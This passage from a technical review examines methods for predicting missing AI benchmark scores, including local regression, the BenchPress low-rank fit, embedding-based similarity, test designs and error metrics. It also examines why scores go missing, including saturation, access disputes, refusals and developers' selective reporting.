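where q is between 0 and 1. It then converts D to a constraint, 1 − 2√(D/largest D), which runs from 1 (keep together) to −1 (keep apart). A version of k-means clustering takes these constraints into account when it forms groups. In *Clustering with Missing Values* (2004), Wagstaff had derived such constraints from the known values of incomplete features. Missing-SCOP also uses the pattern of gaps.

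For example, three models might have 20 scores each. P and Q come from one laboratory, have scores on the same 20 benchmarks and differ by half a standard deviation on each. R comes from elsewhere and shares only five benchmarks with P, but differs from P by a tenth of a standard deviation on each of those. With q = 0.5, D is 2.5 for P and Q and about 15 for P and R. If the largest D in the table is 20, the constraint is 0.29 for P and Q and −0.73 for P and R. The method would try to put P with Q, although R's scores on the shared benchmarks are much closer to P's.

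This could help if laboratories train their models in distinctive ways. Burnham (2025), which Zeng and Papailiopoulos review, found a provider-specific component in benchmark scores besides general capability. But two models can also be missing the same scores because they came out in the same month or the same leaderboard tested them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found no significant loss of accuracy when they removed all other models made by the target's provider, so a shared laboratory seems a weak reason to override the scores.

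The score term is also flawed because it sums differences instead of averaging them. Two models with no benchmarks in common get a score difference of zero, as if they were identical, and only the gap term can distinguish them. It would be safer to divide by the number of shared benchmarks and require a minimum number of them.

After clustering, the adapted SWP gives all members of a cluster the same weight, based on the distance from the target to the cluster's center. The final regression still needs complete inputs, so Fakharian and colleagues propose filling in the missing values with a separate matrix-completion algorithm. Missing-SCOP therefore avoids this step only during clustering.

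### How good the evidence for SWP is

Fakharian and colleagues tested SWP on simulated data and on four sample data sets supplied with MATLAB, all without missing values. They plot mean squared error against w. The best w varies between data sets, and they attribute the common shape of the curves to the bias–variance trade-off. The curves suggest that some weighting can help, but they don't show how to choose w before seeing the test errors.

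Under their starting assumption that one linear formula fits every row with the same error variance, ordinary least squares is already unbiased, and uneven weights can only add variance. Any real gain from SWP on complete data must therefore come from departures from that assumption, such as a curved relation or distinct groups of rows.

For missing data, they report only cluster quality, not prediction errors. They measure it with the silhouette value, which is close to 1 when points lie much nearer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

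| Data set | Gaps filled first | Missing-SCOP | No gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| kmeansdata | 0.7958 | 0.8109 | 0.8606 |
| cities | 0.3802 | 0.3829 | 0.4221 |

Missing-SCOP recovers about 23% of the quality lost to missing values on the first set and 6% on the second. The test also favors the method, because Fakharian and colleagues created the gaps themselves and gave members of the same cluster similar patterns of gaps, with some random variation. Those patterns therefore contained information about the correct clusters. Even if the clusters are better, the predictions may not be.

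*Information in Missing Patterns* (Esmaeili, Fakharian and Amiri Abyaneh, 2020), a later paper with two of the same authors, addresses missing data. Its abstract states that controlled overfitting improves prediction accuracy "in various cases" and that numerical experiments confirm this, but it gives no error figures. Support for using SWP on score matrices therefore comes mainly from the general bias-variance argument and from tests of related methods.

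### Nearest models in the BenchPress matrix

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested two such methods on AI models. The simpler one finds the models closest to the target model, measured by the root mean square of their score differences on at least three shared benchmarks. It then averages those models' scores on the benchmark being predicted. This method was clearly less accurate than BenchPress.

Their per-model regression did much better, although it left 28% of cells blank. It picks the models whose scores correlate best with the target model's, fits a straight line from each one's scores to the target's, and averages the predictions, giving more weight to lines that fit well. The training examples for each line are the benchmarks the two models share, whereas SWP's training examples are whole models.

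A fitted line can correct for a consistent difference between two models, which an average cannot. Suppose a neighbor scores 80, 60 and 40 on three benchmarks and the target scores 74, 58 and 42. The line through these scores is 10 + 0.8 × the neighbor's score. If the neighbor scores 90 on a fourth benchmark, the line predicts 82 for the target, while copying the neighbor gives 90. (The real method requires at least five shared benchmarks.) This correction may be why regression on similar models beat averaging them by so much.

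Zeng and Papailiopoulos fit several one-input lines instead of one regression with several inputs because too few scores overlap, which would make a joint fit prone to overfitting. In the column version, which predicts from correlated benchmarks, a pair of benchmarks often shares only 5 to 12 models. Using more neighbors mainly increased coverage. With the probit transform, which resembles the logit, going from five predictor models to seven raised the share of cells predicted from 74% to 82%, while the median percentage error stayed at 7.7%.

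Neither method clearly beats the low-rank fit. Each model's average and two factors may already capture most of the useful similarity between models in this matrix.

### Similarity from the models' responses

Two models with the same total score can get different questions right. The Product Kernel Perspective Space (PKPS), which *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* introduces, therefore measures similarity from what the models wrote. An embedding model converts every question and every response to a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. The affinity of models i and j is then

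A(i, j) = Σ k(q, q′) s(r, r′) / Σ k(q, q′),

where the sums run over every pairing of a question q that i answered with a question q′ that j answered. The factor k is the similarity of the two questions, and s is the similarity of the responses r and r′. Two responses to nearly the same question count a lot, and responses to unrelated questions count little. The models therefore don't need to have answered any identical questions, or even to share a benchmark.

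The squared distance between two models is A(i, i) + A(j, j) − 2A(i, j). Multidimensional scaling, a standard method, turns these distances into eight coordinates per model. To fill a missing cell, PKPS finds the five nearest models with a score on the target benchmark and averages their residuals, giving closer models more weight. The residuals are what remains of the scores after subtracting model and benchmark averages on the logit scale. BenchPress does the same subtraction, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of using nearest neighbors rather than hidden factors in the last step. PKPS also excludes every model from the target model's developer, so it cannot gain accuracy by using scores from the same developer's other models.

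The tests used tables in which half of the cells were visible. Errors are mean absolute errors in points.

| Data | Models | Low-rank completion | PKPS | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever, 16 tasks | 45 | 9.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Every Eval Ever, 16 tasks | 10 | 10.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| HELM, 18 tasks | 93 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| HELM, 18 tasks | 10 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The combination is a weighted average of the two predictions, with the weight chosen by cross-validation. It cuts the error by 28% in the first row and improves predictions on every task. With all 93 HELM models, the gain is not statistically significant, and the combination is better on only nine of the 18 tasks. Low-rank completion needs many models to estimate its factors, so it is weakest with ten models.

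The 28% may overstate the gain on a table of published scores. In the Every Eval Ever test, each visible cell was based on 16 questions, half of a pool of 32, so a score of 70% has a standard error of about 11 points. Noise of that size hurts any method that has only the scores, while PKPS can still choose its neighbors from the text of the responses. Published scores usually come from complete benchmarks and are less noisy. The tests also hid cells uniformly at random, but developers do not omit scores that way.

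PKPS is cheap to run. Embedding about 30,000 responses and 7,700 questions cost under $2 and took 13 minutes. The obstacle is getting the responses, because most large public leaderboards publish only scores.

Another experiment compares local and global fitting on the same eight coordinates, but for the task of estimating a full score from a few answers. Replacing the five nearest neighbors with a single least-squares fit lowered the error on HELM from 13.7 to 13.2 points with one answer per task, but raised it on Every Eval Ever from 5.3 to 6.1 points with 32 answers per task. So even with a good measure of similarity, neither kind of fit is always more accurate.

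### When to fit locally

A rough calculation shows what a local fit has to gain. Fitting p coefficients to n rows with noise variance σ² adds about pσ²/n to the squared error. If local weighting reduces the effective number of rows to m and removes the global formula's bias entirely, it helps when

bias² > pσ²(1/m − 1/n).

Suppose a benchmark has 20 scores, the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, and weighting leaves 8 effective rows. With three coefficients, the local fit predicts better if the global formula is off by more than about 2.4 points for this kind of model. With six, the threshold is 3.4 points.

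Errors of that size are plausible if the table mixes groups of models whose benchmark scores are related in different ways, such as reasoning models and older chat models. Craig and colleagues prove that when different linear formulas apply in different regions of the data, a lasso fitted within each region has a lower expected error than any single linear formula, under conditions that include enough information in each region. Local fitting can also help when similar models lack scores on similar sets of benchmarks, because the right weights depend on which scores are missing. But if one formula suits every model, local fitting only adds noise.

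The main danger is that something peculiar to one neighbor's score distorts the prediction. Suppose a faulty test setup lowered the nearest model's coding score by 20 points in the earlier four-model example. The prediction would fall by 14 points at w = 0, 8 points at w = 2 and 5 points with equal weights. The fault would not affect the distances, because they are calculated from the input scores and the fault is in the target column. If a neighbor had trained on leaked coding questions, its inflated score would raise the prediction in the same way.

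A model derived from another can be especially misleading. It may match its parent on every known benchmark but differ on the missing one because its developer retrained it for that task. Averaging the neighbors' scores also gives too low a prediction when the target is stronger than all of them.

As with λ, the safest way to choose w is to test several values on hidden scores, including no weighting. Leaving out models from the target's developer during this test keeps near-twins from making a very small w look good. Craig and colleagues also suggest choosing the blend of local and global fits separately for each target, by giving more weight to validation errors on similar rows. With about 20 scores per benchmark, however, one setting for the whole table is more reliable. Recording the effective number of rows and the undivided distance to the nearest model next to each prediction also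 helps. If the effective number is close to 1, the prediction is little more than one neighbor's score, and if the distance is large, that neighbor isn't very similar.

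## Testing whether the predictions work

Researchers choose a penalty, a rank or a degree of local weighting by hiding some known scores and predicting them. They can use the same procedure to check whether the finished predictor is accurate enough to rely on. But the result depends heavily on which scores they hide and how they average the errors, so a predictor can look accurate in one published test and useless in another.

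### Six ways to hide known scores

The next table lists six test designs, roughly from easiest to hardest. A probe benchmark is one that a laboratory runs on a new model to predict the model's other scores.

| Hidden scores | What the predictor still has | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Random cells | Nearly all of the target model's other scores | Filling occasional gaps in a leaderboard |
| Half of each model's scores | The other half | Completing a partly published set of results |
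| Whole models, except for a few probes | The probes and the model's close relatives | Testing a new variant of a familiar model |
| Whole families of models, except for a few probes | The probes, but no relatives | Testing a new developer's first model |
| Models released after a certain date | A few scores and older models | Testing a new release |
| Models stronger than a certain level | A few scores and weaker models | Testing a model that sets new records |

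All six designs hide scores that somebody has published, and these may differ from the scores that nobody has.

Hiding a tenth of the scores at random would leave an average BenchPress model with about 28 of its 31 scores, often including scores on tests closely related to the hidden ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos got their median error of 4.63 points by hiding half of each model's scores, which left the average model with 15 or 16.

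Smola held out whole models, a tenth of them in each round, then estimated averages and correlations from the rest, chose the probes, and predicted the held-out models' other scores. Smola repeated this with five different divisions into tenths, for 50 rounds in total. Smola also tried the two harder designs in the next table with the same ridge predictor, so the table, which gives R² with five probes, shows how much the design matters.

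| Matrix | Random models | Unseen families | Later models | Later models, stricter R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite | 0.719 | 0.382 | 0.718 | 0.371 |
| Text-embedding tasks, 2026 version | 0.764 | 0.602 | 0.734 | 0.515 |
| Epoch AI's benchmark data | 0.475 | 0.369 | 0.635 | −0.963 |

Holding out families lowered R² in all three rows, though the comparison isn't exact because Smola weighted all families equally when averaging their results. The size of the drop varied widely. On the MMLU subjects, R² fell only from 0.919 to 0.899. On an earlier version of the text-embedding data, the held-out R² was 0.868 for one developer's models and 0.318 for another's. Removing other models from the target's provider didn't significantly hurt BenchPress's predictions, but each target kept half of its own scores. Related models probably matter more when the target has only a few scores.

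Predictions for later models look surprisingly good in the fourth column. Much of this comes from how Smola calculates R², which compares the predictions' error with the error from always predicting the older models' average. A method can therefore get a high R² just by predicting higher scores for newer models. Suppose older models average 50 on a benchmark, and newer ones average 80 with a standard deviation of 5. Predicting 80 for every new model doesn't distinguish between any of them, but its mean squared error is 25, compared with 925 for predicting the old average, so R² is 0.97.

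The last column compares the predictions with the new models' own average instead, which would make R² zero in this example. On Epoch AI's data, this change lowers R² from 0.635 to −0.963. The predictions were a poor guide to the differences between new models, which a buyer choosing between two recent releases needs to know. They could still be useful, because nobody would know the new models' average in advance.

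### Typical misses and large misses

Zeng and Papailiopoulos report median errors because a few large misses would dominate an average. Large misses also dominate R², which depends on squared errors. Suppose a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and a predictor misses by 4 points nine times out of ten and by 45 points the tenth time. Its median error is 4 points. Its mean squared error is 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 2,025 = 216.9, compared with 225 for always predicting the benchmark's average score, so its R² is 1 − 216.9/225, or about 0.04.

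Both measures are valid. For a rough profile of a model across many benchmarks, the typical error may be what matters. But a laboratory that skips one particular test can't tell whether its prediction for that test is one of the nine good ones or the bad one.

The two measures also weight benchmarks differently. If all models score within three points of each other on some benchmark, even a predictor with no skill will have small errors there, which lowers the median error in points. Smola divides each error by the benchmark's standard deviation, which corrects for the narrow spread. Percentage errors exaggerate misses on low scores. A 2-point miss is a 50% error if the true score is 4 and a 2.5% error if it is 80.

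### Why BenchPress looks accurate in one test and unpredictable in another

With these five probes, Smola's ridge predictor had an R² of −0.085 on the earlier version of the BenchPress matrix, slightly worse than predicting each benchmark's average. This seems to contradict the median error of 4.63 points.

The estimated correlations had implied an R² of 0.756. Smola calls this the plug-in R², the share of variance that the probes would explain if the estimated correlations were exact. In the earlier example, with coding and debugging as inputs and web tasks as the target, the correct correlations give a plug-in R² of 0.642, and the predictions achieve it. If the correlation for coding is 0.05 too high and the one for debugging is 0.05 too low, the plug-in R² rises to 0.79 while the realized R² falls to 0.59. The rule that chose Smola's five probes selects for the highest plug-in R², so it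 tends to pick benchmarks with overestimated correlations.

Smola also estimated how much of the shortfall came from missing probe scores. A held-out model may lack published scores on some or all of the five probes, so Smola used whatever scores were available and skipped models with none.

| Matrix | Promised R² | Expected with missing probe scores | Realized R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.920 |
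| Pooled leaderboards | 0.709 | 0.606 | 0.593 |
| BenchPress, earlier version | 0.756 | 0.571 | −0.085 |

Missing probe scores account for nearly all of the shortfall on the pooled matrix, but less than a quarter of it on BenchPress. Smola attributes most of the remaining BenchPress shortfall to errors in the estimated correlations. Consistent with this, pairwise correlations raised R² to 0.301, and they also helped in the earlier comparison.

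The difference between the matrices is a less likely explanation. Smola's matrix is denser than the later one, but when stricter thresholds made the later matrix similarly dense, BenchPress's median error was only about 4 points.

The choice of predictor doesn't explain the conflict either, because nearly the same method did well in one test and poorly in the other. Smola also tried matrix completion with a fixed number of factors on the same five probes, and R² was −0.144. A nearly identical method had a median error of 5.10 points in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's half-hidden test.

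The number of known scores probably matters a lot. BenchPress's targets kept 15 or 16 scores on average, while Smola's had at most five. If the probes had the same coverage as an average benchmark in that matrix, a held-out model would have had scores on only 1.7 of them on average.

Squared error adds to the gap. BenchPress's median error is 46% of the 10.04-point error from predicting the benchmark average. If the two sets of errors had distributions of the same shape, R² would be about 0.79. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that their errors include a few very large ones, so the true R² is probably lower, but they don't report it. Extreme predictions can strongly affect R². In Smola's results on BenchPress, up to 4% of predictions fell outside the possible range of scores, and moving them to the nearest possible value raised R² by 0.067 under one selection rule and by 0.193 under another.

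The two results are therefore compatible. BenchPress usually comes within a few points when it has about 15 scores, while a predictor that has only one or two scores and relies on badly estimated correlations can do worse than predicting the average. The −0.085 is also imprecise, since each round held out only eight or nine models. Another selection rule reached 0.053, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two rules is −0.292 to 0.568. Running BenchPress on Smola's splits and reporting both measures would allow a direct comparison.

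### The BenchPress test on later models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested BenchPress on 27 newer models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. They chose the period before looking at any errors and required more than 20 scores per model. For each model, they trained only on models released earlier, between 23 and 59 of them. They then gave BenchPress some of the model's scores, chosen at random, and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

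These medians include the scores that BenchPress was given, which count as errors of zero. Suppose a model has 25 scores and BenchPress is given ten of them. The overall median is the 13th-smallest of the 25 errors. Ten of those are zeros, so the reported figure is the third-smallest of the 15 errors on hidden scores. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores, so with ten known, its reported error of 0.5 points is the smallest of the 11 errors on its hidden scores.

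Grouping the 27 models by their number of scores shows the effect. Each entry is the median of the reported errors in that group.

| Scores per model | Models | One known | Five known | Ten known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–25 | 7 | 9.9 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| 27–40 | 11 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| 43–79 | 9 | 9.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

With ten known scores, the models with the fewest scores appear by far the easiest to predict. This is because nearly half of the errors in the first row are zeros, compared with less than a quarter in the last.

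Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't report the error on hidden scores alone, but we can estimate it. We can use each model's number of scores to work out which hidden error was reported as the median. If the hidden errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, we can then scale that error up to estimate the median hidden error. The median of these estimates over the 27 models is about 9.5 points with one known score, 6 with five and 5 with ten. Going from one known score to five clearly helps, but going from five to ten reduces the error by only about one point, instead of the two suggested by the published figures. The estimate for ten known scores is close to the 4.63 points found in the half-hidden test, which counts only hidden scores and had about 15 known. Large misses are more common than a bell curve implies, so the true errors may be somewhat higher.

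The test is easier than a real forecast in other ways too. Zeng and Papailiopoulos dropped hidden scores for which BenchPress could make no prediction, presumably on benchmarks that no older model had taken. They also filtered by the models' release dates, not the dates of the scores, so an older model's row can include results measured after the target came out. They chose the rank and the penalty using the full matrix, which contained the 27 targets. This last problem is probably minor because there were only two factors and one penalty to choose.

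Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested whether the age of the training models matters. They predicted scores for the newest third of the models from three known scores each, and errors were significantly lower when they trained on the middle third than on the oldest third. A matrix that nobody updates will therefore probably get worse at predicting new releases.

### Does the better model come out ahead?

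A buyer may care less about exact scores than about which of two models is better. To test whether the predictions rank models correctly, Zeng and Papailiopoulos reused the half-hidden design and compared pairs of models on the same benchmark. At least one score in each pair was a prediction.

| True gap between the models | Share of pairs in the right order | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Any gap | 83.8% | 589,830 |
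| At least 1 point | 86.3% | 561,283 |
| At least 2 points | 88.0% | 531,498 |
| At least 5 points | 92.1% | 454,090 |

Guessing would order 50% of the pairs correctly. But many pairs are easy to order, because the matrix contains both tiny models and frontier models. About 23% of the pairs are less than five points apart. BenchPress would order only about 56% of these close pairs correctly if the published percentages applied to all pairs pooled together. The published percentages are medians across benchmarks, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that BenchPress is little better than guessing for close pairs.

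Picking out the top models is also harder than ordering a random pair. BenchPress recovered 72.4% of the models in the top tenth of a typical benchmark, and 83.9% of those in the top 30%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give no ranking results for a simple baseline, such as each model's average score, so we can't tell how much of this success comes from the two hidden factors.

### Models stronger than any in training

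The most direct test of extrapolation to stronger models is *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025). It compares 11 methods for query-efficient benchmarking, which estimates a model's score on a benchmark from its answers to some of the questions. The comparison covers 19 benchmarks, with full results for at least 84 models on each. Some of the models were source models, whose answers to every question were available for training. The rest were targets, and each method could use a target's answers to at most 50 questions.

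The simplest method takes 50 random questions and reports the share that the model gets right. When the researchers randomly divided the models into sources and targets, every other method beat this one on more than half of the benchmarks. One of the best methods, also among the simplest, takes a random set of questions and fits a ridge regression from the source models' answers on those questions to their full scores. On average, it reduced the error by 37% compared with the plain share of correct answers. Selecting the questions carefully mattered much less than modeling how the answers relate to the full score.

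The researchers then used the weaker models as sources and the strongest as targets, as happens when a laboratory evaluates a new frontier model. Most methods were no longer more accurate than simply using the share of correct answers as the estimate. On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, the researchers trained the regression on models with less than 80% accuracy. It still helped with targets below 80%, but its errors grew for targets above that level.

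A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the source models average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a sample of 50 questions adds noise of about 7 points. The best regression then multiplies the distance between a model's sample score and 60% by 10²/(10² + 7²), or about 0.67. For a target with a true score of 65%, the prediction averages 63.4%, which is slightly too low, but its typical error (root mean square) is 4.8 points, compared with 6.7 for the plain share of correct answers. For a target with a true score of 90%, the prediction averages about 80%, and its typical error is about 10 points, compared with 4.2 for the plain share. The regression was fitted to models whose true scores were mostly near 60%, so it pulls a much stronger model's score too far toward 60%. Shrinkage caused the same problem for the best baseball players.

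Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely each target's answers matched those of the source models. The learned methods had larger errors on less similar targets, while the plain share of correct answers was about equally accurate for all targets. One method based on weighting still had a modest advantage for stronger models.

These results don't give an error for BenchPress or Smola's predictor, which use scores from other benchmarks. But matrix prediction has the same problem with stronger models, and it has no unbiased sample of the target model's answers on the benchmark to guard against it. The share of correct answers in such a sample would be a fair estimate of the score, however unusual the model is. Without one, the estimate depends entirely on relations learned from other models.

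### A forecast for SWE-bench Verified

In early 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues attempted a harder kind of extrapolation in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, forecasting the scores of future models, which had no known scores. Their preferred method first uses a straight line to predict, from the release date, the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. It then uses an S-shaped curve to convert the rating into a benchmark score.

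The first test covered six methods, 38 models and six older benchmarks. The models were sorted into four groups by release date. Each method was trained on the first group to predict the second, then on the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the root mean squared error, in points, for the best models at each date.

| Intermediate step | Starting from the release date | Starting from training compute |
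|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| General factor from other benchmarks | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The general factor did best, but the researchers used Chatbot Arena ratings for their forecasts because nearly all frontier models had them. They predicted that in January 2026 an agent with a simple scaffold would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and the best agent would score 87%.

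The second forecast turned out somewhat too high. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 when it released the model in November 2025. If that was still about the best result in January, the forecast was off by about six points, which is less than the typical error in the earlier tests. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because their method ignored the growing use of computing power at answer time. One possible reason for the overestimate is that their curve rises toward 100%, so it will be too high if some tasks are faulty.

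The forecast of 54% is harder to score because it applies to the researchers' own scaffold, which stopped after 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in that scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. A fair test would require running a January 2026 model in the original scaffold.

One forecast for one benchmark is weak evidence about the method in general. It does show how to test forecasts fairly, since the researchers published theirs before anyone could know the result.

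### A minimum test

The following steps would avoid the main problems in the tests above.

1. Choose a cutoff date. Train only on scores that were public by then, and test on models released later.
2. Remove other versions of the target model. Report separate results with its whole family removed.
3. Give the predictor the same number and kind of scores that it will have in real use. If a laboratory plans to run five probes, the test should use those five.
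4. Recompute averages and correlations, and choose the penalty, the rank and the probes, without using the test models.
5. Calculate errors only on hidden scores, and report how many of them the predictor couldn't predict.
6. Report the median error, the root mean squared error and the share of misses above 10 points. Add an R² against the test models' own average.
7. For the strongest test models, report the average signed error, which shows whether predictions are consistently too low.
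8. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole models, because errors for the same model tend to go together. In repeated splits, the training sets also overlap. After correcting for this, Smola's intervals were 2.6 times as wide as the naive ones.

A test should compare the predictions with simple baselines. The benchmark's average score is the easiest baseline to beat, and the model's own average, adjusted for the benchmark's difficulty, is harder. The score of the same developer's previous model is a natural baseline for a new release, as is the highest score to date for a model that may set records.

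The most demanding baseline is to run part of the target benchmark. For a model that gets 70% of all questions right, a score estimated from a random sample of 50 questions has a standard error of 6.5 points and a median error of about 4.4. That is about as accurate as BenchPress with half of a model's scores known, and it works just as well for a model unlike any other. Fifty multiple-choice questions cost very little to run, so a prediction for such a benchmark is worth using only if it is more accurate than the sample. Prediction is more useful for benchmarks made of long agent tasks, where running 50 can be expensive.

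## Why scores are missing and how that biases predictions

The missing scores may differ systematically from the published scores used in all of these tests. Some causes of missing scores are harmless, but others bias predictions by several points, and this bias can't be detected from the table.

### Seven reasons for an empty cell

The next table classifies the common reasons scores are missing. Each reason's class depends on how someone decided what to run or publish, so it can change if that decision changes.

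| Reason | Usual class | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark is newer than the model | MAR, given the release dates | The developer reports only those older models that did badly on it: MNAR |
| The benchmark is saturated | MAR, if developers drop it because earlier models are near the maximum | The developer drops it after a disappointing result: MNAR |
| The run costs too much | MAR, if the money goes to models with strong known scores | A random draw decides which models to test: MCAR. The tester abandons runs that start badly: MNAR |
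| Outsiders lack access | MAR, if the same recorded rule applies to every model | The developer restricts access because of what the model can or can't do: MNAR |
| The model refused or the run failed | MCAR for random outages, MAR if failures follow a recorded subject | Runs fail mostly on tasks that the model can't solve: MNAR |
| The developer did not test | MAR, if the decision depended only on scores in the table | The decision depended on private results: MNAR |
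| The developer tested and did not publish | MNAR | The developer chose what to publish before seeing the results: MCAR or MAR |

New benchmarks appear with almost every model release. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 covers five cybersecurity benchmarks, including two newly added ones, CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym. Older models have no score on a new benchmark unless someone goes back and runs it on them. Release dates explain these gaps well, but the gaps mean that nearly all the models with scores on a new benchmark are recent and strong.

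Developers also stop reporting scores on old benchmarks. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores for these models on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Several frontier models score above 90 on MMLU, so another result would add little information. The paper treats such gaps as often deliberate and not as evidence of weakness, but adds that developers may also omit a benchmark because of cost, strategy or positioning.

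Developers can also stop reporting scores on a benchmark because it is faulty, not just because it is saturated. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that it had stopped reporting scores on that benchmark, and it urged other developers to do the same. It had found flawed tests and evidence that models had seen the problems in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark are broken too. If a developer drops a benchmark for all its future models, whether a model's score is missing doesn't depend on how well that model would have done.

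A score can also be missing because the benchmark is unpopular, which need not depend on what the score would have been. *InfiX-V1* (2026) chose benchmarks for its own model from 44 candidates, based on how many of 24 other model reports included each one and how noisy and redundant each was. It kept 23. It left out MMLU because a cleaner variant had replaced it.

Scores can also be missing because of limited time, not just limited money. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the model's scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 at two levels of reasoning effort, but its ARC-AGI-3 score at only one, because the testing window was short. In a matrix with one row per model, the ARC-AGI-3 cell would be empty if the builder used only scores from the higher effort level.

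Access rules can leave scores missing. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because of a conflict over data retention. Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, while ARC Prize requires every provider it tests to keep no data. Neither rule depends on how well the model would score. Outsiders also could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5, the version without Fable's safeguards, because Anthropic had not released it publicly, according to the same article. If a developer holds a model back because it is unusually capable, the missing scores will tend to be high.

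Fable 5 also refused many questions or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, the evaluation company Vals AI measured 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Neither figure is Fable 5's own accuracy on the full test, so a careful curator might leave the score blank. Refusals were concentrated in biology and cybersecurity, so a benchmark's subject partly predicts whether its score is missing. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) uses safety refusals as an example for both its missing completely at random (MCAR) and missing not at random (MNAR) simulations. Either label can be right, depending on what triggers the refusals.

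Failed runs also cluster in particular models. *SlopBench* (2026), a test of repetitive writing, is missing 232 outputs (1.15% of the total), all from three of its 18 models. One of these, GPT-5.6 Luna, is missing 77 of its 270 workplace-chat outputs. The missing outputs had little effect on the ranking. Rescoring all models on only the scenarios that every model had completed moved seven models, but each stayed within its published range of ranks.

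### Uneven reporting and withheld scores

Reporting only some results is easy to confuse with leaving out results because the scores are low. Only the second practice makes the gaps missing not at random (MNAR) in the way that most worries people who build predictors.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers released with their models, looking at seven topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. They rated the detail of each report from 0 to 3. Developers averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third-party evaluators, and reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers differ considerably in how they report chemical and biological tests.

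These ratings measure how fully developers report, so they can't show that the missing results were bad. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at model developers, who gave several explanations for the gaps. One interviewee said that developers often run evaluations only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Others mentioned a lack of staff and of good tests. The explanation closest to withholding was that companies avoid reporting on the environment because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". This doesn't show that companies hide bad benchmark scores, since the remark is about environmental disclosure and a company can avoid an embarrassing number by never measuring it.

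Many papers state the second claim without measuring it. *GardenBench* (2026) states that developers often publish their evaluations selectively, and that outside researchers have obtained lower scores than developers reported. These lower scores suggest that published results are too high, which is a different problem from unpublished results being low. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) mentions the admitted manipulation of Llama 4's benchmark results, but states that widespread intentional misconduct is hard or even impossible to prove.

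The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test several private versions of a model there, publish one score and withdraw the rest. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. This is direct evidence that developers test more than they publish, but the researchers never saw the private versions' scores, so they could not check whether Meta published the best one. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

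Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models to see how much a developer could gain by choosing which rating to publish. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the difference, but a developer could still publish the higher rating. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing more versions, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

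Part of the gain is the same luck that inflates the best of several reasoning settings. If the noise is independent, the best score among 27 equally good versions is on average about 2 standard errors too high, or about 20 rating points given the margins of error in Cohere's experiment. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, though, so their noise is correlated and the best score is inflated less. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) found that the noise in the ranked score was correlated across a family of fine-tuned models, at 0.46 when they resampled questions and 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects. At those correlations, the best score among 27 versions would be about 1.5 and 0.6 standard errors too high, respectively.

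Outsiders don't know how many hidden versions there are or how similar they are, so Yang and Chen calculate how many there could be before a claim loses statistical support, rather than trying to correct the claim for them. Hidden versions are a secondary problem on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where 391 of 394 claims that one model beats the model ranked just below it lacked statistical support even assuming no hidden versions were tested.

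Chatbot Arena's private model versions are missing whole rows of a score matrix. There is less evidence about individual missing cells. Ho and colleagues tested whether models look more capable on benchmarks that leading developers report than on those they don't, using nine reported and ten unreported benchmarks, all from 2024 or later. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, about a fifth of a year's progress at the rate they measured. Random divisions of the benchmarks often gave differences about as large, with p-values between 0.1 and 0.37.

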